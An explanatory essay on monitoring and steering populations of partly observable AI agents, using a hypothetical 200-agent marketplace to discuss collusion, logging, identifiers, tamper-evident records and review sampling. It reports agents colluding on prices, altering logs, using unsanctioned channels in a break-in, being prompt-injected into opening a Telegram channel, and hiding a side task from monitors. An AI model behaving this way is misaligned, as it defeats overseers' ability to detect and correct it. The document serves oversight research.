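# Monitoring and steering populations of AI agents that can be only partly observed

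## What it means to oversee a population of agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools or messages with little step-by-step human direction. Examples include a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, and a program that collects quotes from suppliers and places orders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes the mechanism as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

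A population is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share an owner or a goal. Two agents that edit the same spreadsheet or buy from the same limited stock belong to one population, even if they never exchange messages. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, use the narrower term "society" for many autonomous agents, each with its own objective, under shared rules. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that jointly write one piece of software are not a society in this sense, because none of them has an objective apart from the common task. They still count as a population here, since a mistake by the planner affects the other two.

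The overseer is whoever is responsible for watching and correcting the population, whether a developer, a firm that deploys agents, a platform operator or a public authority. For now the job is often small. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected agents across business functions. More often, agents working for different people came into contact by accident in a shared document, calendar or codebase. Walmart already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still human.

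In a hypothetical online marketplace, 200 purchasing agents run by 20 firms buy supplies, and the marketplace operator is the overseer. The operator sees every public offer and every trade, but no private messages. It has activity logs from 120 of the agents and none from the other 80. The 200 agents form 19,900 possible pairs, any of which could be in private contact. The operator therefore has only partial observability, meaning that its records leave out part of what the agents did, said or computed, so different situations can look the same to it.

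### How acceptable agents make an unacceptable group

In a group of 200 agents, what each agent does depends on what the others do, so the group's behaviour is not the sum of 200 separate behaviours. Checking each agent and admitting those that pass is therefore not enough to oversee the group, because a test of one agent holds the others fixed or leaves them out. Lee and colleagues point to experiments in which populations developed strong collective biases although the individual agents had none.

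*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting failures by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and it includes any outcome in which some agent could have done better without another doing worse, even if there is no open hostility. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competitors in a market.

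A small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents can miscoordinate. Two agents share a score and cannot agree on anything beforehand. One sees either a cat or a dog. It can switch a light on or off as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal too. The pair gains 10 points if the partner guesses correctly and loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Since the agents have not agreed on what the light means, removing the wall is the sound choice, because it guarantees a net gain of 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro instead used the light, with "on" for cat, after noting in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. Its partner, GPT-5.2, took "on" to mean dog and treated this as the natural convention.

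Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with copies of itself, so a developer who had tested it only against copies would have found nothing wrong. Using a stronger model doesn't reliably help either. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy that several far larger models missed, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol pays for the wall much less often than GPT-5.2 did. Results from this game so far give mixed support to Hammond and colleagues' view that it is reasonable to expect miscoordination to fade as general capabilities improve.

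A toy problem with one light bulb is weak evidence about agents that can talk, but being able to talk doesn't ensure that agents coordinate well. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two compatible features to add to the same software, along with a channel for messages. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke commitments, and misunderstood what their partners were doing.

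Agents can come into conflict without ill will or any contact with one another. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of many assistants, each with a different user, that share an online service with a cap on requests. Each assistant serves its own user well by sending requests freely, but together they exhaust the cap. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models fished from a shared lake, grazed a common pasture and managed pollution. Even the most advanced models of the time sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that when resources are scarce, a greater variety of models and more learning by each agent make dangerous overload more likely. On that account, the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication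 helps or harms, and an overseer could not learn that ratio by inspecting a single agent.

For collusion, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three selling agents that could message one another and had no instruction to collude. One tried a higher price, the others followed, and the market price climbed step by step. The effect seems to weaken fast as competitors multiply. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents told to value future profit raised prices 36% above the competitive benchmark, four raised them 11%, and five only 3%. That is some comfort to a marketplace with 20 firms, though less than it appears, since perhaps only three of the 20 buy any given product. (The 200 agents are buyers, so their version of a cartel would hold bids down at the suppliers' expense.)

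These categories all depend on the agents' goals, but some group failures can happen whatever those goals are. For example, one agent can pass on a fabricated figure, or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and the rest may act on it. Hammond and colleagues treat such weaknesses separately, as risk factors.

### What the overseer is missing

The operator of the marketplace lacks several sorts of information, and the remedy for one does little for another.

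Some agents may not be on any list. The operator counts 200 agents because it has 200 accounts, but one account may run several agents. Reid and colleagues note that an agent may be able to start further agents, and that each running copy has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. If a firm's purchasing agent started five helpers to scout prices, the operator would still count one agent. Copies also start and stop, so a register is soon out of date.

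The channels agents use to communicate can also go unrecorded. These include private messages, shared files and improvised meeting places, such as the unsanctioned message board that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found agents had used in the July 2026 break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. When two firms' agents interact, each firm keeps its own log, and nothing joins the two by default. Agents can communicate even without a message channel. In the pricing experiments of *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which follow an earlier design by Fish and colleagues, agents can communicate only through the prices they set, yet prices can still rise above the competitive level.

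Even with a list of every agent and a record of every message, the operator could not read what goes on inside the models. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not match what they do. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that among the pricing agents they studied, most of those that wrote about price wars never waged one. An overseer who relied on the text would have reported threats that the agents did not carry out.

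Some records exist, but nobody has time to read them. If each of the 120 logged agents produces 500 entries a day, reading them all at half a minute per entry takes 500 hours for every day of trading. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) concludes generally that a single supervisor cannot review every decision of a fleet of agents, so oversight becomes a matter of where to direct scarce attention. This shortage differs from the others because the evidence exists, and a supervisor can recover it by choosing better what to read. No amount of reading can recover a message that nobody stored.

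### The observation model

Let s be the full state of the population at some moment, which consists of every agent's instructions, memory and model, every message in transit and every open order. The overseer receives only O(s), where the function O keeps only what the records capture. Based on O(s), the overseer chooses an intervention u, which may be to do nothing. The population then moves to a new state that depends on the full state s, on u and on chance.

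Hayler and colleagues model the agents themselves as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of the same kind. Each agent has its own observation function and acts on its own history of observations and actions. The overseer, like the agents it oversees, sees only part of what is going on.

Suppose two states, s and s′, give the overseer the same records, so that O(s) = O(s′). Any analysis of the records, by a person or a model, is some function f of the observation, and f(O(s)) = f(O(s′)). A monitor that raises the alarm in one state therefore also raises it in the other, and more computing power or a better classifier can't change this. The overseer's prior knowledge can still favour one state, but if both states were certain to produce these records, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged.

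In the marketplace, suppose that three firms' agents, all among the 80 without logs, buy copier paper.

- In state s, the three have agreed by private message that none will bid above €92 a pallet. If one breaks the agreement, the other two will outbid it on its next orders.
- In state s′, the three have never exchanged a word. They run on the same model and read the same public price index, and each works out €92 as the most its principal should pay.

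Every bid and every trade is identical in s and s′. In both cases, the operator sees three buyers who stop at €92 week after week, and the suppliers complain equally. No statistic computed from the trade data can tell the two cases apart. If the three agents had been among the 120 with logs, the records might have differed, showing visits to the price index in one case and not in the other. Whether the operator can distinguish s from s′ therefore depends on O, and so on what somebody earlier decided to record.

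Tran and Yu produced something close to this pair in an experiment. They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against either a rival that copied the agent's last price or one that cheated by undercutting. Then they let each trained agent play against a copy of itself. Both pairs reached a profit score of 0.96, on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a full cartel. To test whether anything held the high prices in place, they cloned the running market, random draws included, and forced one agent in the clone to cut its price by 10% for one period. In the pair trained against the copying rival, the other agent did not react. In the pair trained against the undercutting rival, it matched the full cut, well beyond the partial response expected from a firm that maximises only its current profit. Only the second pair therefore had a way to punish a defector, which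 economists require before they call high prices a cartel.

The result is limited because the model is tiny and the punishing behaviour appeared in four of nine training runs. The pair without punishment also isn't quite an honest case, since its customers pay cartel prices too. But it needs a different remedy, because breaking up an arrangement is pointless when the agents have no arrangement and are simply stuck in a habit.

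The experiment also shows how an overseer can distinguish two states when O(s) = O(s′). The two states gave the same records until the researchers intervened, and different ones afterwards. An overseer is therefore unable to tell two states apart only if no intervention available to it would make their records differ. Formal results on what observers can recover make this condition precise. The marketplace operator's interventions are more limited than the researchers' were. It can't clone agents that belong to 20 firms. It might place an unexpected bid of its own for copier paper and watch how the three agents respond, but it would have no untouched copy of the market for comparison, and one noisy response would be weak evidence.

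### Detecting, attributing, steering and stopping

In its call for research *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for methods to "detect, attribute, discourage, and control" unsafe behaviour in multi-agent systems already in use. These are separate tasks, and an overseer may have enough information for one but far too little for another.

Detecting means establishing that something is wrong with the population. It requires a quantity that behaves differently when something goes wrong, and a baseline for how that quantity behaves when nothing is wrong. It doesn't require identifying the agents involved. For example, an operator who sees firms' bids in anonymised form could still notice that paper prices had stopped responding to demand.

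Attribution means tracing an outcome to particular agents and their principals. The operator needs records that fit together across firms and show who did what, in what order, and who handed which task to whom. It also needs grounds for saying that the outcome would have been different if a given agent had acted differently. Sometimes there is no good way to attribute an outcome. When the three sellers' prices climbed step by step, the first mover raised a price, which any seller may do, and the others responded to the market. Reid and colleagues accept that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

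Steering changes incentives, information, rules or connections to move the population towards a chosen pattern of behaviour. An operator can steer without first attributing anything, for example by hiding rival bids from all 200 agents until an auction closes. But it needs a measure of the outcome and a fair idea of how the population will respond. The ambiguity between s and s′ makes that response hard to predict. Hiding bids would make the secret agreement harder to police, because its members could no longer see at once who had broken it, but it would not affect three agents that take their ceiling from a public index.

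Stopping is the most demanding in practice because the overseer has to learn quickly which running processes to halt, who has the power to halt them, and what they have already set in motion. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks will always work on agents that operate faster than people can follow, interact with one another and take irreversible actions. The marketplace operator can suspend an account, but the agent keeps running on its firm's computers and may return under another name. A circuit breaker, which halts all trading once some measure crosses a threshold, works without identifying the agents at fault, but it also stops agents that have done nothing wrong and can't recall goods that a supplier has already shipped.

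## Deciding what to record and who can record it

An overseer has to choose which records to require before anything goes wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three options that recur in later proposals: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and need not store anything. It suits clear rules such as a spending cap, but it would not help much with the three buyers of copier paper, because nobody knows when the first €92 bid is made that it will matter. The operator needs stored records to examine that bid later.

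Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents, unlike human ones, can be built to document their own activity automatically and in detail. But keeping any record has drawbacks, and different companies hold different parts of the record.

### What each record is for, and what it costs

An agent identifier is a tag attached to an agent's requests or other outputs. The simplest kind shows only that an AI agent is involved. A more specific one identifies a single running copy and connects it to the people and companies behind it, which is what the marketplace operator needs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this connection identity binding. Somebody authenticates a person or company, then ties that identity to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car's number plate, and as with number plates, the register behind the tag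 can stay closed to the public.

Such identifiers would let the operator see whose agent placed a bid. If helper agents carried their parent's identifier, the operator could also see that five price scouts belonged to one firm. An ordinary login token can't do this, because it covers a single service and doesn't link helpers to the agent that started them. Identifiers take up almost no storage. The main risk is that if records of an identifier's activity leak, attackers learn which agents are worth attacking and which websites they visit, and so where to plant malicious instructions.

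An identifier can also carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent may use. The operator should treat these as unverified claims. Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs. Outputs and tool calls (requests to outside software, such as a search or a payment) show what the agent did, and inputs show what it was responding to. If a web page contained a hidden instruction to bid no more than €92, a log of outputs alone would show that a buying agent stopped at €92 but not why. Missing inputs also make it measurably harder to trace a failure to one agent. But inputs are the bulkiest part of a log and among the most sensitive, since they can include contracts, emails and customer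 files. Chan and colleagues (2024) note that European data protection law may treat such logs as personal data. Any written reasoning in the log can also reveal trade secrets, such as the highest price a firm is willing to pay.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that a bank whose agents sign up clients could not practically log every model call, reasoning step and tool call, because storing and processing the data would cost too much. They give no storage figures. For the marketplace, storage alone looks manageable, and making sense of the logs will probably cost more than storing them. Its 120 logged agents produce 60,000 entries a day. If each entry held the full text given to the model, say 400 kilobytes, the total would be 24 gigabytes a day, or nearly 9 terabytes a year. Most of that would be repetition, since agent software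 commonly resends the conversation so far with every call. Storing each new piece of text only once, at perhaps 4 kilobytes an entry, would cut the total to about 88 gigabytes a year.

Srikumar and Nguyen would log high-stakes deployments in more detail than the rest. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests ranking deployments for real-time monitoring by the stakes of the agent's actions, whether those actions are reversible, and how much freedom the agent has to choose tools and remember past sessions. The same ranking works for deciding how much to log. A binding order is hard to reverse, so the operator would want a record of everything that led up to it, but much less about an agent that only browses.

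Cybersecurity teams also save effort by sampling, such as by recording one network packet in 1,000. If the operator of a population of agents keeps a random 10% of log entries, it will have both the sending and the receipt of a given message only 1% of the time, and all four entries in a linked set only 0.01% of the time. It would do better to pick 10% of purchase orders and keep every agent's entries about them.

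Records of messages between agents show who was in contact and what they agreed, which is what the operator needs to know about the three paper buyers, but they also expose the most about a firm's dealings. A list of who messaged whom and when, without the text, exposes less and would still show whether there was any contact. But agents can acquire new, unrecorded channels while they run. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used a malicious instruction to make an agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted and answered messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram.

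A delegation chain is the series of hand-overs by which one agent's task passes to other agents. A record of it shows who authorised each step, and within what limits. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasted days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A record that only named the buyer as authorised would not reveal the mistake. The operator also needs to know the limit at the time of purchase and when the agent last checked it. Such records are small, but they reveal how a firm organises its buying.

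### Who holds which record

When an agent acts for one firm, uses a model rented from a second, and operates in a marketplace run by a third, none of the three firms has the whole trace.

- The deploying firm holds the agent's instructions, memory, permissions and tool calls, because it runs the software around the model.
- The model's developer, or whichever vendor hosts the model, holds the text of each model call and the account that paid for it. It doesn't see what the firm's software did before or after the call.
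- The platform holds every offer and trade made on it.
- A tool provider, such as the publisher of the price index, holds the requests made to its own service.
- A cloud host can see how much computing a deployment uses, and may be able to infer sensitive information about its customers from that.

Chan and colleagues (2024) found that model vendors were offering business customers services that didn't log inputs or outputs, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. An overseer that asked a vendor for its logs a week after a suspicious trade might find that none were left.

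Without anyone's cooperation, a platform sees only what reaches its own servers: the account, the network address, and the time and content of each request. It can guess from inhuman speed that a user is an agent. It can't rely on the network address to identify an agent, since addresses change and several users may share one. It can't see the agent's instructions, its private messages, or what it read elsewhere.

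Evidence about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was split between two companies. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in an evaluation it was running. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. The link emerged only when the two investigations met.

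Chocron and colleagues propose a way to match an agent's observed activity to the model vendor's records, with the vendor's help but without the owner's. An authorised investigator secretly chooses distinctive markers, such as invented reference codes in a support message, and places them in content that the agent will read. The investigator notes when the agent reads the content, then sends the markers and a narrow time window to the vendor. The vendor searches its logs for model calls that contain enough of the markers, and returns the matching session and account. A hostile owner might filter out odd-looking codes, so the investigator can instead use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's particular combination of subject, layout and style. Removing those features makes the agent worse at its job. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with plain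 codes when nobody is trying to evade them, and say the subtler markers still work when owners do try.

The marketplace operator controls the pages on which agents see offers, so it could plant codes easily. It already knows which marketplace account placed each bid, but the codes would give it a way to discover that accounts in the names of different firms use the same vendor account, or that several agents are behind a single marketplace account. The method doesn't cover a firm that runs its model on its own machines, and it depends on vendors that keep logs and are willing to search them.

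### Standards and legal duties in 2026

Some of the identity infrastructure now exists as working products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, surveys them in a companion volume on agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests under a published internet standard, RFC 9421. Only the holder of a secret key can make such a signature, but anyone can check it, so a website can confirm that a request came from that agent. The network company Cloudflare uses parts of the same standard to verify signed agents. From the signature alone, a website can identify the product making the request but not the customer it is acting for.

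Delegation standards are meant to fill that gap. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that an agent should prove both who it is and what its user has permitted it to do, rather than log in as the user. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, supports credentials of this kind. Alibaba, Cisco and Okta have drafted a framework that extends them across several hand-overs. Agents that software creates, copies and destroys within minutes remain difficult to handle, because permanent credentials are impractical for them.

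These schemes may not work together. Reid and colleagues warn that agents in a shared marketplace will struggle to use common infrastructure if the main vendors adopt different standards or implement the same ones differently. They also warn that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting the systems. The Singapore Consensus describes agent infrastructure as less mature at detecting and remedying harm.

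Developers disclose less. Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed an "agent card" that would accompany an identifier and list details such as the underlying model, its past incidents, the agent's tools and the goals its user had set. The Singapore Consensus asks model developers to supply verifiable information about a model's origin and capabilities, and to announce changes big enough to require a fresh check. Reid and colleagues note that a firm currently can't find out which models its counterparties use unless a shared agreement requires them to disclose it. The marketplace operator could easily demand this information. If it knew that the three paper buyers ran on the same model, an innocent explanation for their identical bids would become more plausible.

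The clearest legal duty to keep logs is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act also requires that people can effectively oversee such systems. Neither duty applies yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the high-risk obligations now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent is high-risk only if it falls within certain regulated products and their safety components, or within eight areas of use such as education and the administration of justice. Buying office supplies is not one of these, so the logging duty probably won't apply to the marketplace even once it takes effect.

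Other governments have mostly issued guidance. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged them to support identifiers that show which developer is accountable. China's internet regulator went further in 2026 and called for a central platform where anyone checking an agent could look up its developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. A Chinese standards committee also tells operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. In the United States, the standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. The Singapore Consensus describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This seems to overstate the agreement, because the passage it quotes from Article 12 requires automatic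 recording but doesn't mention tampering.

### Keeping logs out of the agents' reach

An agent can alter a log if the log is stored in a file the agent can edit. It may do so without intending to deceive, for example while clearing old files to free up space or following a hidden instruction. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in had to contend with altered records. A log that an agent writes about itself is also closer to the agent's own account of events than to an independent record. The safest arrangement is to route all of the agent's tool calls through separate software that writes the log and immediately sends each entry to a store for which the agent has no password.

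The stored logs also need protection from outsiders. The Singapore Consensus reports that Google's guidance on agent security treats logs as a target for attackers because they can contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls.

A firm could still edit its own records after the log is moved, and a hash chain is a standard way to make such edits detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same code. Each log entry eᵢ gets the code hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ), which depends on the entry and the previous code. If someone changes entry 500, its code and every later code change too. Anyone with write access could recompute the whole chain, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest code. The marketplace's firms could each send the operator one code an hour. The operator would learn next to nothing about their business,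 but it could later check whether the log a firm handed over was the one that existed when it sent the code.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the firm never logged, or one that it logged falsely from the start. Neither can the signed records that Reid and colleagues recommend, in which each participant signs the log of its own agents' actions. They note that the signature commits the participant to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened. Comparing two firms' records helps, because if one firm logs a message between them and the other has no record of it, at least one log is wrong. The firms need common identifiers and shared definitions to make such comparisons, because a field called "authorised" may mean "approved by a manager" at one firm and "within budget" at another.

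### How much to collect in one place

The case for central collection is that it can reveal patterns that no single firm can see. Each of the three paper buyers can have a complete and accurate log of its own agent and still know nothing about the other two. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest correlated price movements across agents as one sign of collusion, but computing those correlations requires data from many firms. In finance, the American derivatives regulator already collects identifying details from traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

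The same paper also covers the case against. If agents do more of what people used to do, records of agents will reveal more about the people who use them. These records are also easier to gather than older kinds because so much agent activity passes through a few companies. Governments or those companies could use them for surveillance, and thieves could take everything at once from a poorly secured store. If tools and services turned away agents that lacked approved identifiers, users would feel pressure to rent agents from approved vendors, however intrusive those vendors' logging was. Chan and colleagues (2025) add that reduced anonymity can deter whistleblowers.

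A marketplace operator that held every agent's reasoning would know every buyer's maximum price. If it also sold goods, or leaked the data to suppliers, it could harm the buyers more than a cartel of three harms the suppliers.

The two sides are closer than they look, because access can vary in detail and in amount. Chan and colleagues (2024) distinguish between totals, records with names removed, and fully identifiable records. They also distinguish between letting the overseer see everything, run approved searches, or only request particular files for a stated reason. Removing names would do little to hide a firm's identity in a market this small, because anyone who knows the paper trade could probably recognise a firm from its weekly orders. Providing totals, or particular files on request, is more promising.

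Differential privacy lets parties share totals by adding random noise to a published figure, so that one party's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose the operator wants to know how many of the 200 agents privately messaged another firm's agent this week. One agent's log can change that count by at most 1. With ε = 1, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a true count of 40 would typically come out between 38 and 42. If the firms don't trust the operator with the raw figures, each can add the noise before reporting, which raises the standard deviation of the total over 20 firms to about 6. Hiding a whole firm's contribution instead of one agent's takes ten times as much noise if each firm has ten agents.

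That is accurate enough to show that private contact has doubled, but not to identify the three agents involved, because the method is designed to hide any one agent's contribution. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, because each answer reveals a little more.

Firms can also share what they have learned from their data without sharing the data. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which the payments network Swift had 13 banks improve fraud detection by exchanging patterns instead of customer records. Fraud is a favourable case because every bank wants to catch it, whereas buyers in a cartel would have no such reason to help detect the cartel.

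### The marketplace operator's plan

For the marketplace, this suggests recording trades and identities centrally and leaving nearly all other records with the firms, in a form they can't change without being noticed.

| Record | What the operator learns | Who holds it | The operator's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, with firm, model and version | Whose agent acted, and which agents share a model | Operator | Required for all 200 agents and any helpers they start |
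| Offers and trades | What happened in the market | Operator | Keep all of them |
| Tool calls and outputs | What each agent did | Deploying firm | Full detail for anything that leads to an order; hourly hash to the operator |
| Inputs | What the agent was responding to | Deploying firm, and the model vendor for a time | Firm keeps them; operator sees them on request, for a named order |
| Messages between agents | Who was in contact, and when | Both firms | Firms log parties and times; the text stays with them unless an investigation needs it |
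| Delegation chain | Who authorised a purchase, and up to what limit | Each firm, for its own part | Signed authorisation attached to every order |

The operator already receives logs from 120 agents, and under the plan it would collect less from them than it does now. It can't make the firms behind the other 80 keep logs, but it does control access to the marketplace. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest giving agents a separate entrance that allows more requests, so that firms have a reason to use it. The operator could open that entrance only to agents that met the plan's requirements. A firm that didn't want to be recorded could still send its agent through the ordinary website, posing as a person, and the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software are unreliable.

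## Spending limited review effort

Once the records exist, somebody has to read them. Suppose the marketplace's logs divide into 10,000 traces a week, each covering one purchase by one agent. If a trace has 30 entries and each entry takes half a minute to read, a trace takes 15 minutes. Two full-time reviewers, with about 75 hours a week between them, can read about 300 traces, or 3% of the total.

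### Random samples

The simplest plan is to review a random 3% of the traces, or 300 out of 10,000. If 1% of all traces are bad, the sample will contain three bad ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the reviewers find nothing wrong in the sample, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all traces are bad, which could still be 100 traces.

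Random sampling is much less effective for rare events. If only 10 of the 10,000 traces are bad, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewers would have to read about 2,600 traces, which would take 650 hours.

On the other hand, with random sampling the operator doesn't need to know in advance what misconduct looks like, and firms can't predict which traces to keep clean. If the firms hold the logs, the operator should draw its sample only after they have sent that week's hash codes, so that no firm can alter a requested trace undetected.

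These figures hold only if a reviewer can recognise a bad trace by reading it alone. A reviewer couldn't do that with the three agents buying copier paper, because each trace shows only an agent that looked at prices and stopped at €92. The reviewer would have to read all three traces together to see the harm, and the chance of drawing all three is about 0.03^3, or 0.003%. If the same three agents bid every week for 50 weeks, the chance of drawing all three of a week's traces at least once is still only about 0.1%.

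The operator must therefore sample related agents together. Suppose it groups the traces in threes, by product and week, and draws 100 groups each week. The reviewers still read 300 traces a week, but the chance of drawing the paper buyers' group is 3% in any week and 78% over 50 weeks.

Traces in a set tend to resemble one another, so 300 traces drawn in sets provide less information about ordinary faults than 300 drawn separately. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each set and ρ is the correlation within it. With sets of three and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so the 300 traces give an estimate of the overall fault rate only as precise as one from 150 independent traces.

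Related agents are also hard to identify. The 200 agents form more than 1.3 million possible groups of three, too many to check one by one, so the operator has to rely on clues such as a shared product, a shared model, a delegation chain or a record of contact. Sorting by product would group the paper buyers together, but it would miss three firms that had agreed to divide the orders so that one won the paper, another the toner and the third the envelopes.

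Harm can also be spread over time within one agent's work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. It also cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden side task across several code submissions. Monitors that just saw more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they accumulated caught it. Reviewers who read related traces together may likewise need to carry their notes from one week to the next.

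### Reading the riskiest traces first

Risk-weighted sampling gives suspicious-looking traces a higher chance of selection. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 traces are bad, and 80 of these are among 2,000 unusually large orders. If the reviewers read 240 large orders and 60 others, they will find about 10 bad traces, compared with about three in a random sample of 300.

Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, tested this idea on recorded conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. They drew 100 traces at random, 100 with at least 10 customer messages, and 100 using signals that take little compute and need no language model, such as failed tool calls, repeated calls and customers who rephrase a request. Three annotators, who didn't know how each trace had been chosen, judged whether it would give a developer a plausible idea for improving the agent. They judged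 that 54% of the random traces would, compared with 74% of the long ones and 82% of those chosen using signals. Both selective methods clearly beat random sampling, but the difference between them could be due to chance.

A trace that is useful to a developer doesn't necessarily show harmful behavior. Most of these signals pick out agents that are struggling, and three agents that collude competently would show few of them. The same scoring could steer reviewers away from the paper buyers. To catch them, the operator would need a signal from the market, such as several firms repeatedly stopping at the same price.

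The operator can't see inside the firms' models, but this may not make it much harder to spot agents that are likely to fail. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) reports that visible behaviour over a whole run predicted failure about as well as signals from inside the model, though not in every setting.

How a trace's step scores are combined also affects what reviewers see. Suppose one trace has one step with a risk score of 0.9 and 29 steps at 0.1, while another has 30 steps at 0.2. The average ranks the second trace as riskier (0.2 against 0.13), although the first contains the step that most needs checking. *TRACER* (2026) found that agents' failures tend to come from a few sharp spikes in uncertainty, and that scores based on the maximum preserve these spikes, while sums and products dilute them. But the maximum would miss harm that an agent spread over many mild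 steps, so the operator may also want to compute a running total.

A risk-weighted sample doesn't represent the whole population. Ten bad traces in 300 would suggest a rate of 3%, when the true rate is 1%. To correct this, the operator can weight each bad trace by one divided by its chance of selection. A bad large order, which had a 12% chance, then counts as about eight, and any other bad order, which had a 0.75% chance, counts as about 133. The operator must record these chances, as *Harness-Bench* (2026) did when it over-sampled unsuccessful runs from a collection of 6,864.

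The corrected figure is right on average but varies a lot from week to week. Sixty readings would turn up a bad trace among the ordinary orders in only about one week in seven. In the other weeks, the estimate would leave out all 20 of that group's bad traces. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a paper on labelling texts, describes a compromise that selects texts by their predicted error but mixes in 10% uniform sampling for stability. Reviewing some traces at random also gives an overseer a chance to find misconduct that nobody thought to score.

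### A cheap filter before costlier review

Instead of reading a sample, the operator could have software check every trace and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. If the check costs c per trace, human review costs C per trace, and the software passes on a fraction ρ, the average cost per trace is c + ρC. As *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) points out for a similar arrangement, this is cheaper than having a person review every trace whenever c is less than (1 − ρ)C.

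For the marketplace, almost any filter meets that condition. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model judged agents' steps at $0.0003 each, or about 1 cent for a trace of 30 entries. If 15 minutes of a reviewer's time costs $10, the filter pays for itself when it settles more than one trace in 1,000 without a reviewer. *StepShield* also applied simple rules first, which settled 74.2% of steps without the model. In the marketplace, those rules would cut the weekly bill from $90 to $23, a small saving compared with the reviewers' pay. Longer traces and stronger models would cost more, but reviewers' attention would probably remain the scarce resource.

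How much review effort a filter requires depends on its false-alarm rate. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 traces are bad, and that the filter has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags nine bad traces and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. The table shows the results for other false-alarm rates if recall stays at 90%. In practice, recall usually falls when the operator makes a filter less sensitive to reduce false alarms.

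| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Weekly reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 5 hours |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 27 hours |
| 10% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 252 hours |

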